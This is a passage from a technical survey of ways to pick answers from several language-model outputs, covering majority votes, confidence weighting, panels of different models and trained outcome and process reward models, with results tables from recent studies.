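Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove a condition under which agreement guarantees a correct answer. They call a model's errors on a problem diffuse at level L if the most probable wrong answer accounts for at most 1/L of the total probability of being wrong. Since that total can't exceed 1, no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, and any answer that does must be correct. At L = 2, a probability above 50% is enough, but at L = 1 every error can fall on the same answer, so no level of agreement is enough.

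L depends on the correct answer, so it has to be measured on problems with known answers. Khanbayov and Kurban measured it on vision models that read values from charts, using eight versions of each chart drawn in different styles. On problems where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which corresponds to thresholds of 67–75%. But half of those problems had an L below the median, so a wrong answer could still pass the threshold. To guarantee that no wrong answer passes, the threshold would have to be based on the model's lowest L on any problem.

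Small samples make agreement look stronger than it is. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers and never gives any other, the winner of a vote over eight candidates gets 64% of the votes on average, because the winner is whichever answer happened to come up more often. Training a model to agree with itself can also lower its accuracy, which fell in all five runs when Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a model on its own most common answers. They attribute the drop to the training, which rewards agreement and so makes the model's errors less varied.

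### Weighting votes by confidence

One way to try to correct a vote is to weight each candidate by the model's confidence in it. This confidence-weighted vote needs little extra computation, because the model already computes token probabilities as it writes. A simple measure of confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens in a candidate. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, which averages the log-probabilities of the five most probable tokens at each step and reverses the sign. The result is high when one token dominates, because the other four then have very low probabilities. It is 1.6 if each of the five has a probability of 20%, and 3.7 if one has 96% and the other four have 1% each.

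In the example with eight candidates, A has four votes and B has three. B can win the weighted vote only if its candidates' average weight is more than a third higher than A's. Confidence rarely made that much difference in Althoubi's data. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, or 280 combinations. The methods used signals such as token probabilities, entropy and length, and one combined six signals. Weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

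None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly fourteen expected by chance. Too few results differed for the tests to detect small gains, but any gain was small. The average improvement on the largest benchmark was 0.15 points.

A signal can also reverse when the model's mode changes. In the 8B model, a higher probability for the answer token was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. Asking the model to state its confidence is no more reliable. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues weighted votes by a stated confidence from 0 to 100. With this method, Qwen3-32B scored 17.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 28.2% for a single answer and 25.1% for a plain vote.

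Kong and colleagues report gains from comparing confidence early and late in the reasoning. They found that on problems a model solves less than 20% of the time, wrong programs had slightly higher average confidence than correct ones. They argue that a model should be uncertain at first, while several approaches are still open, and confident at the end. Their consilience score is therefore the average confidence over the last part of the reasoning minus three times the average over the first part. In one example, only four of 128 programs for a problem about paths in a tree were correct. The program with the highest average confidence was based on a false assumption that the model accepted immediately. The program with the highest consilience score was correct, and the model had spent the first 2,048 tokens of that attempt questioning the assumption.

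With 64 candidates, choosing the one with the highest average confidence did worse than choosing at random in seven of eight tests. One version of the consilience score beat random choice in all seven tests that used it, by 0.5 to 9.3 points. The score also helped a software agent choose among 32 possible edits, raising the share of faults fixed from 23.0% to 26.9% with one model and from 65.3% to 67.3% with another.

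These results don't contradict Althoubi's, because most of them compare the chosen candidate with a random one, and several concern code, where an ordinary vote isn't possible. Althoubi asked whether confidence improves a vote that already works. An appendix to the consilience study also gives figures for that comparison, using a vote weighted by rank. The candidate with the highest score out of N gets a weight of N^p, the second gets (N − 1)^p, and so on down to 1. At p = 0 this is a plain vote, and a higher p favours the top-ranked candidates more strongly. HMMT is a difficult mathematics contest, and Qwen here is a model with 80 billion parameters.

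| Model and benchmark | Single candidate | Plain vote | Weighted, p = 0.5 | Weighted, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT | 76.6% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen, HMMT | 52.5% | 57.0% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA-Diamond | 71.7% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 60.5% | 68.0% | 68.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 93.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 69.4% | 76.0% | 75.7% | 82.7% |

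Light weighting changes little in any row. Heavy weighting raises Qwen's AIME score by 6.7 points, or two problems out of thirty, but lowers GPT-OSS-20B's HMMT score by 6.0 points. Most of the AIME gain doesn't depend on the penalty for early confidence, since weighting only by confidence in the last fifth of the text gave 81.3%. GPT-OSS-20B's plain-vote score on GPQA-Diamond is also surprisingly high. Komiyama and colleagues got only 70.1% from that model with five candidates, although its single-candidate accuracy was just four points lower in their tests.

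Other differences between the studies could also matter. None of Althoubi's signals tracked how confidence changes over the course of a candidate, and eight candidates leave less room for reweighting than 64. Kong and colleagues tried several versions of their score and several values of p without correcting for the number of comparisons. On this evidence, the plain vote is still the stronger choice when answers can be compared. On HMMT, picking the GPT-OSS-20B candidate with the highest consilience score reached 80.7% at best, 12 points below the vote.

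## Correcting a vote with programs or other models

Reweighting a model's own candidates rarely changes the result of a vote, so correcting a wrong majority usually requires evidence beyond those candidates. A system can sample more solutions, have the model write a program that computes the answer, or query a different model. Each of these methods can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

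### Counting rescues and regressions

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) defines an override as any change from the majority answer to a different one. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, so the change in accuracy is (rescues − regressions) / cases.

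The change in overall accuracy shows only the difference between rescues and regressions. Over 1,000 cases, a method with 30 rescues and 5 regressions gains 2.5 points, and so does a method with 225 rescues and 200 regressions. The second method turns 200 correct answers from the vote into wrong ones, and a slightly different mix of questions could turn its gain into a loss.

The same change also equals the override rate times the share of overrides that are rescues minus the share that are regressions. If the more careful method made 50 overrides, its gain is 5% × (60% − 10%) = 2.5 points. A method can therefore have a small effect because it seldom overrides the vote or because its overrides are unreliable.

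### Eight more attempts

Ma and Zhang used 150 problems from five recent mathematics contests and three open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek's R1-8B. They took a majority vote over 16 candidates, then collected eight more responses and overrode the vote only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer. For each model and problem, they took votes on three separate sets of 16 candidates, making 1,350 cases in total.

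The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one candidate was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was among the candidates only 43% of the time (95% interval 32–56%). In the other cases there was no correct answer to select, so fixing them requires generating new ones.

The eight responses came from one of three sources. In the simplest version, the same model wrote eight more ordinary solutions. In another, it wrote eight Python programs that had to compute the answer, for example by exhaustive search or exact arithmetic. Ma and Zhang ran the programs and discarded any that merely printed a number. In the last version, one of the other two models, the helper, solved the problem eight times. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points.

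| Source of the eight responses | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

More reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the vote. When the vote was wrong, fewer than five of the eight new solutions agreed on an answer about 60% of the time, and at least five repeated the wrong answer another 31% of the time. This is expected, since the new solutions were drawn from the same distribution as the original ones.

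Programs repeated the wrong answer less often. At least five of the eight did so in 11% of the cases where the vote was wrong, and they overrode the vote in 20%. At k = 5, they produced 38 rescues and 9 regressions (right answers made wrong), a net gain of 29/1,350, or 2.1 points. The stricter rule, k = 6, gave a similar gain, with 35 rescues and no regressions.

The benefit of using programs to correct a vote seems to depend on running them. In an earlier version of the experiment, Ma and Zhang took programs written by GPT-OSS-20B and either executed them or asked the model to predict their output. Execution led to 15 overrides of the vote and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions led to no overrides. However, the 15 overrides covered only five distinct problems, and a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. Many programs also gave no usable answer.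 Under the strictest rule, the lack of a usable answer was enough to prevent an override in two-thirds of the cases where the vote was wrong.

Requiring more agreement made overrides rarer but didn't reliably make them better. For the more accurate helpers, the share of overrides that were rescues fell from 84% at k = 7 to 54% at k = 8. The unanimous overrides involved only five problems, too few to show that unanimity is a bad sign. However, a low regression count at a high k may only mean that the method almost never overrides the vote.

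### The stronger model on its own

A more accurate helper gave the largest gains in the table, but anyone who has such a helper could use it alone. The next table compares the percentage of problems solved by the combinations and by the helper alone at k = 5, the setting most favourable to the combinations.

| Weaker model + helper | Weaker model, 16 candidates | Combined | Helper alone, 16 candidates | Helper alone, 8 candidates |
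|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B + GPT-OSS-20B | 69.6 | 76.7 | 81.3 | 78.0 |
| R1-8B + Qwen3-30B | 69.6 | 83.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B + Qwen3-30B | 81.3 | 86.0 | 84.2 | 84.0 |

The combined method uses the same eight helper solutions as the last column, plus 16 candidates from the weaker model. The extra candidates did not help with R1-8B. With GPT-OSS-20B, the combined method scored two points higher, but the margin of error includes zero.

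The rule explains why the extra candidates add so little. If five or more of the helper's solutions agree, the combined method returns the same answer as the helper's own vote. Otherwise it uses the weaker model's vote, which is seldom more accurate than the stronger model's on problems where the stronger model's solutions disagree. Raising k lowers accuracy because it sends more problems to the weaker model. At k = 8, the combinations with R1-8B scored 8 to 14 points below the helper's eight-candidate vote.

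Ma and Zhang conclude that it makes sense to try the more accurate model on its own before building an override around a weaker one. They didn't compare the two approaches at equal cost, so a cheap model that calls an expensive helper only on some problems could still be worthwhile.

### A jury of different models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) describes a method in which a panel of several separately trained models each solve a problem once, without seeing one another's work, and the most common answer is selected. The panel can also verify candidates from another model, with each candidate scored by how many panel members reached the same answer.

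Liu predicts how accurate such a panel will be from three measured quantities. The first is a, the average accuracy of its members. The second is ρ, the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always fail on the same problems. The third is the shared-misconception rate s, the probability that a model, when it errs, gives the wrong answer that other erring models tend to give.

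The calculation starts by drawing a probability p for each problem from a beta distribution with mean a. The higher ρ is, the more p varies, so that some problems are easy for every member and others hard for every member. Each member is then right with probability p. A member that is wrong gives the shared wrong answer with probability s and otherwise an answer that nobody else gives. Writing b for 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all M members agree on a wrong answer is

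s^M × the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)b + j)/(b + j).

The product is the chance that every member errs, and s^M is the chance that they then all give the shared answer. Liu calls the result the shared-error floor because no rule based on agreement can detect these cases. The formulas give the following results for four models that are each right 70% of the time.

| Error correlation ρ | Shared-misconception rate s | All four wrong | All four give the same wrong answer | Vote right |
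|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.05% | 95% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.3% | 0.8% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 12.3% | 8.1% | 77% |

Error correlation lowers this panel's accuracy much more than the shared misconception does, but the misconception largely determines how often a unanimous panel is wrong. The last column is somewhat optimistic because the formula counts every tie as a win for the correct answer.

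Liu tested the predictions on seven benchmarks. On five, they came within three percentage points of the panel's real accuracy. They were too high on the two AIME contests, which have only 30 problems each. Liu predicted 75.6% for 2024, where the panel scored 70.0%, and 53.1% for 2025, where it scored 43.3%. Assuming a single shared wrong answer is too crude for MMLU-Pro, where models can converge on several of the ten options. The simple formula predicts that the panel will be unanimously wrong on 41% of those questions, but it was unanimously wrong on only 14%. Liu therefore used the measured shares of several common wrong answers, which brought the prediction to 15.5%. These inputs must all come from problems with known answers, and Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough.

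Errors are less correlated between different models than between repeated samples from one model. Across five benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.68 for one model resampled, 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 for models from different companies. Even at 0.47, the errors are far from independent. By the survey formula in the previous section, four voters with that correlation provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, compared with 1.3 at 0.68.

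### The jury against trained verifiers

Liu also used the panel to choose among 12 candidates from Qwen3-235B, and gave the same candidates to four trained verifiers. The panel consisted of DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Selection method | MATH subset | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the 12 | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
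| Process reward model, 7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Process reward model, 72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| Outcome reward model, 72B | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Verifier that writes out its checks, 14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Panel of other models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Coverage | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

The panel had the highest score on every benchmark, though the outcome reward model tied it on AIME 2024. On the MATH subset, its lead over both process reward models was statistically significant, but its one-point lead over the outcome reward model was not. GPQA-Diamond tests the trained verifiers outside mathematics, their specialty. On that benchmark, the panel clearly beat the smaller process reward model, but its lead over the larger one could have been due to chance.

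These results show that agreement between models can be a better signal than a trained score, but the panel had a large advantage. A reward model processes a candidate once, while the panel contributes three new solutions, some from models that may be better at the task than the one that wrote the candidates. Liu's tests on AIME 2024 suggest that the panel members' own ability matters. A four-model panel that included Qwen3-235B and answered directly scored 70.0%. Removing Claude or Kimi lowered this to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. The GPQA-Diamond scores are also low, about half of what Komiyama and colleagues obtained from the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, so the ranking may not hold for stronger candidates.

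To reduce the number of model calls, Liu queried two models first and the other two only if the first two gave different answers. This matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem on the MATH subset and 3.2 on AIME 2024.

Agreement among different models is also a useful sign that an answer in mathematics is right. All four models agreed on 85% of the problems in the MATH subset, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA-Diamond they agreed on only 13% of the questions, and 77% of those answers were right. Liu examined the six unanimous errors on GPQA-Diamond and found that two were grading mistakes. In one of the other four, all the models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole, the customary unit, but the answer key used kJ per gram.

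### Different models, same mistakes

Much larger comparisons also find that models from different companies repeat one another's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

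Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company added about 2 points to the agreement rate, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 13.5 points. A panel of the best available models is therefore likely to be less diverse than the list of companies suggests.

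Some of this agreement comes from bad questions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Strong models make few errors, so flawed questions account for a larger share of the errors they appear to make. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve missed 107 of them, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same answer. A newer model audited the 107 questions and classified 65 of the answer keys as wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

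Bad questions can't explain all the errors that models share, and these errors can have a large effect on voting. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models make the same mistakes.

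That conclusion needs qualifying, because the vote beat eleven of the 15 models. The models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged 74.6%, almost ten points below the vote. The vote did worse than the best model partly because many weaker models could outvote that model. Manrique and colleagues also stress that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is little evidence of what the models collectively know.

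Adding models doesn't remove shared errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate of a vote on two-option questions as the number of equally accurate models grows without limit. If each model is right 70% of the time and the hidden variables that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the vote is still wrong about 23% of the time.

### When a mixed panel helps

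Liu's favourable results and the Colombian ones are compatible because they use different baselines. Liu mostly compares a panel with repeated samples from one model, or with trained verifiers, and acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. On a programming benchmark in the same study, the panel passed 90.9% of problems and its best member passed 93.3%.

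In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) notes the same difference in research on panels of judges, where earlier favourable results compared the panel with its average member. Kohli had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. On one set of questions, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On another, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Weighting their votes by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the data, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

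A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member when the other members are weaker, even if their errors are independent. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time votes with two that are each right 70% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. The vote is right if the strong model and at least one other are right (0.9 × 0.91), or if the strong model is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.49). The vote is therefore right 86.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong model alone.

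Suppose instead that the question has many possible answers and two wrong models never give the same one. If ties go to the strong model, the two weaker models can outvote it only when both are right, and accuracy rises to 94.9%. Voting among the same three models can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether their wrong answers coincide. This makes panels better suited to competition mathematics, where Liu's models were never unanimously wrong on AIME, than to multiple-choice tests in law or medicine.

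Evidence from other fields fits this account. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical tests, all twelve models voting together scored 88.0%, about the same as the best single model at 88.3%. The best committee of four, chosen after the results were known, scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost. Six smaller models voting together scored 85.1%, less than the best of them alone, at 86.8%. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 359 bioengineering questions and tried every possible panel of three, five or seven. The three most accurate models together scored 90.0%, the same as the best model alone, and the top five scored 91.1%, a gain of about four questions. The best panel of five, again chosen after the results were known, scored 92.5% and included a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters.

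Liu argues for the panel because users rarely know in advance which model is best for their problems. This is a good reason to use a panel when users have no problems with known answers to test on, since a vote usually beats a model picked at random. If they have a few hundred such problems, testing each model alone is simpler. The 305 Colombian questions were enough to separate Gemini 3.1 Pro from all fourteen other models, but not to rank the next three.

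## Scoring candidates with trained reward models

A trained reward model scores candidates with less compute than a panel of other models needs. It learns to score them from earlier solutions to problems with known answers.

### Training an outcome reward model

Montgomery and colleagues used a typical training method. They took 32,000 mathematics problems and drew one solution to each from each of ten reasoning models. They deleted the models' long private reasoning, kept the solution written for the reader, and used a program to compare its final answer with the reference answer. They dropped every problem on which all ten solutions were right or all ten were wrong, because such problems offer no contrast to learn from. They trained on 11,420 groups of solutions.

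The reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, here one with 1.5 billion parameters. Montgomery and colleagues replaced its last layer, which scores the possible next tokens, with a small network that produces a single number, r, for the whole solution. For a correct solution c and a wrong solution w, the pairwise ranking loss (also called the Bradley–Terry loss) is

−log σ(r_c − r_w), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

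The loss function subtracts the wrong solution's score from the correct one's, turns the difference into a probability that the correct one ranks higher, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the penalty. If the correct solution leads by 2, the probability is 88% and the penalty is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the penalty is 0.69, and if the wrong solution leads by 2, it is 2.13. Training lowers the average penalty over all pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. Four correct and six wrong solutions make 24 pairs.

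This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Montgomery and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squared scores to keep them near zero, but a score is still not the probability that a candidate is correct.

The older alternative, which Cobbe and colleagues used, trains the model to judge each solution separately as correct or incorrect. *HSRM* (2026) compares this loss with the pairwise loss and a third that learns a complete ordering of the list, using the same architecture and candidates for all three. The pairwise loss ranked candidates best. Best-of-N needs only a ranking, and learning a complete ordering forces the model to rank correct solutions against one another unnecessarily.

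### Where step labels come from

People can label the steps, as in Lightman and colleagues' public PRM800K dataset. The cheaper method is to have a model finish the solution several times from each step and derive the step's label from those continuations.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares these methods. For the continuation labels, the team finished each solution eight times from every step and called the step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. They also had a large language model judge the steps. The table shows how well the resulting models found the first wrong step on ProcessBench, a set of solutions with human step labels, and how often they picked a right answer from eight candidates. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions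 with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The methods rank in opposite orders on the two measures, though their best-of-8 scores are within a point of one another. A human label records whether a step is correct, while a continuation label estimates the chance of eventual success, which also depends on the model that writes the continuations, because a strong model can recover from a wrong step. *Athena* (2025) used a reasoning model to write the continuations, and more than 98% of steps were labelled "correct", which left almost nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to keep only solutions where the continuations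 and the judge agreed on the location of the error. The resulting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached an F1 of 73.5 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 67.6%, and many later studies use it as a baseline.

Conversely, a step can score well without bringing the solution any closer to an answer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a correct step that merely restates the problem.

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, propose scoring a prefix, the part of a solution written so far, by its gain. Six small models try the problem eight times each with the prefix and again without it, and the gain is the rise in their success rate. If they solve a problem 5% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with the prefix, the gain is 40 points. Subtracting the unaided rate separates a helpful prefix from an easy problem. But it can't change the order of candidates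 for one problem, because they all share the same unaided rate, and both prefixes in each of the study's training pairs come from the same problem. Any advantage in best-of-N must therefore come from something else, such as the pairwise loss or the use of several models to write continuations. Zhou and colleagues estimate that Math-Shepherd, an earlier dataset of continuation labels, took 18.5 times as much computation as their own labels.

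### Turning step scores into one number

The common rules for combining step scores take the minimum, the product, the mean or the last step's score. Suppose a process reward model scores four candidates with three steps each. The highest value in each column is in bold.

| Candidate | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
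| 2 | 0.90, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.65 | **0.47** | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.99, 0.45, 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | **0.80** |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.80, 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.31 | **0.98** | 0.73 |

Each rule selects a different candidate. The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step, while the mean lets two strong steps offset a doubtful one. The last-step rule ignores the early problems in candidate 4, which makes sense only if the last score already accounts for the earlier steps. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used, penalises longer solutions. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.60, and thirty give 0.21. The geometric mean removes that penalty by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of steps. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers models that reason about images, the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules.

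Zhang and colleagues argue that the right rule for combining step scores depends on the labels. If a score is the probability that a step is correct, the product or the minimum makes sense. If it is the probability of reaching the right answer from that step, the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same uncertainty repeatedly. Their results only partly support this. When they trained a model on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels, the last-step rule scored 65.4% and the product 64.3%. But for another model trained by the same method, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, the last-step rule scored 63.1% and the product 64.9%.

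Zhou and colleagues' test results are consistent with the argument. For a model that estimates the value of each position, the last score worked better than the mean or the minimum. For an ordinary step classifier, the minimum worked better than the mean, but they don't report trying the last score. The type of score a model outputs can also limit the choice. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for models that output probabilities and the minimum for those that output unrestricted real numbers, whose product would have no clear meaning.

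Studies disagree on how much the rule matters. Owolabi's thesis, *A Comparative Study of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language Models* (Rochester Institute of Technology, 2026), compared methods at fixed computing budgets and found that the choice of verifier and rule, particularly last-step scoring, substantially affected results. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found only marginal differences among the four rules in the table, with the minimum slightly ahead. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last step and the product were within a point of each other on average for each of three generators. The meaning of the scores is a reasonable guide to a first choice, and comparing rules on problems with known answers takes little extra computation because the step scores can be reused.

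### A correct answer that appears only once

The best argument for scoring is that a reward model can pick a correct answer that appears only once, as the judge did on the AIME problem where only one of 200 candidates was right.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) measures this advantage on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On 3,483 puzzles for which the 32 candidates included both right and wrong answers, a majority vote chose wrongly 24.7% of the time and a trained verifier 3.1%. Countdown is a favourable case, and a program could check its answers exactly by doing the arithmetic. The result shows how much a good scorer can recover, but the gain may not carry over to problems that are harder to check.

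A lone correct candidate has to outscore every wrong one to be selected. Suppose a verifier ranks a correct candidate above a wrong one 95% of the time, and 31 of 32 candidates are wrong. If the 31 comparisons were independent, the correct candidate would come first only 20% of the time (0.95^31). They aren't independent, because they all involve the same correct candidate, so the true figure is between 20% and 95%. It is nearer 95% if the verifier's errors are concentrated on a few correct solutions that it scores very low. Pairwise accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a verifier finds rare correct answers.

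### Harder problems and new subjects

Reward models get worse on problems harder than those they were trained on. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the human labels all came from MATH. The model trained on them had an F1 of 62.6 on MATH solutions and 44.3 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The F1 of the model trained on continuation labels fell from 47.3 to 19.8 between the same two sets.

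Reward models can do just as badly when the subject changes. In *Fin-PRM* (2025), the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gained less and less from extra candidates on financial questions and eventually did worse than a majority vote. A process model trained on financial reasoning matched or beat the vote. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests models that score translations of ordinary text into formal logic. On the style of logic used in training, an outcome reward model ranked a correct translation above a wrong one 76% of the time. On six other styles, it did so 51–58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A process reward model also scored 76% on the training style, but scored 77–80% on three of the new styles and 56–63% on the other three.

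A verifier sometimes helps outside the domain it was trained on. Montgomery and colleagues trained theirs only on mathematics, but using it to choose among 32 candidates raised accuracy on GPQA's science questions from 56.9% to 63.9%, about as much as majority voting did.

Lee and colleagues trained outcome and process reward models on all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, and both did much better than when trained on one subject at a time. The process model was better in mathematics, but across the 14 subjects the two were about equal. Lee and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the step labels outside mathematics came from another language model and contained errors. When they deliberately corrupted labels in mathematics, the process model's accuracy dropped sharply. The second is that solutions were longer, which gave the process model more steps to misjudge. If a model wrongly rejects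 2% of correct steps, a fully correct solution of ten steps passes 82% of the time and one of fifty steps only 36%. The process model lost more accuracy than the outcome model as solutions grew longer. There is less evidence that length made it worse at selecting answers, because the correlation across subjects between average length and the process model's gain over a majority vote was −0.06, practically zero.

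### Solutions from newer generators

Reasoning models make mistakes and then correct them, a pattern missing from the training data of early process reward models. PRM800K's annotators stopped labeling at the first error, so a reward model trained on their labels has no examples of a correction.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that accounts for steps that repair earlier errors. For each step, the model estimates the probability that the step breaks a sound solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. Suppose the first step is certainly sound, the second breaks the solution with probability 0.9, and the third repairs a broken solution with probability 0.8 and can't break a sound one. The probability that the solution is sound falls to 0.1 after the second step, then rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8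 = 0.82 after the third. Training uses both human step labels and final-answer labels.

They compared scorers on the 500-problem subset of MATH. The figures are percentages of problems solved, averaged over pools of 8 to 128 candidates.

| Scorer | Llama-3-70B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single candidate) | 43.6 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Trained on human step labels | 57.2 | 79.9 | 46.0 |
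| Trained on final-answer labels | 60.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 60.6 | 82.4 | 61.0 |
| Break-and-repair model | 61.2 | 83.3 | 63.3 |

The model trained on human step labels helped a great deal with the older Llama model and hardly at all with Qwen3-8B. With the DeepSeek model, it did worse than picking a candidate at random. That last result is less conclusive for two reasons. Gan and colleagues used the last-step score for every process model, which may not suit one trained on human labels. Also, 51.6% is very low for a reasoning model on these problems, and many of its solutions may have stopped before reaching an answer. If so, the better scorers did well partly by picking out finished solutions.

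Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is older than the DeepSeek model and still helped with it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also reports favourable results with this scorer, using it to rank the opening steps of 64 attempts by reasoning models and continuing only the most promising. On several combinations of model and benchmark, continuing eight or fewer attempts was about as accurate as finishing all 64. This is an easier test than scoring full solutions, because openings contain few corrections.

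A scorer trained on output like the generator's can do better with far less computation. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) describes a two-layer network that scores a reasoning model's attempts from the internal states the model produces as it writes. The network was trained on 10,000 attempts with automatically checked answers. Weighting votes by its scores worked better than weighting them by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores on every benchmark and model tested, by up to 4.2 points.

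The size of the generator seems to matter less than the kind of text it writes. Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer on solutions from models averaging about 7 billion parameters, and it still chose better answers from a 32-billion-parameter model as the number of candidates grew. Zhang and colleagues were more pessimistic because Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 69.9% on candidates from a 72-billion-parameter model, just below the majority vote's 70.2%. But this scorer beat the vote on five of the seven benchmarks. Its average was lower because of MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, where it scored 76.4% and the vote scored 84.9%.

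### Right answers reached by wrong steps

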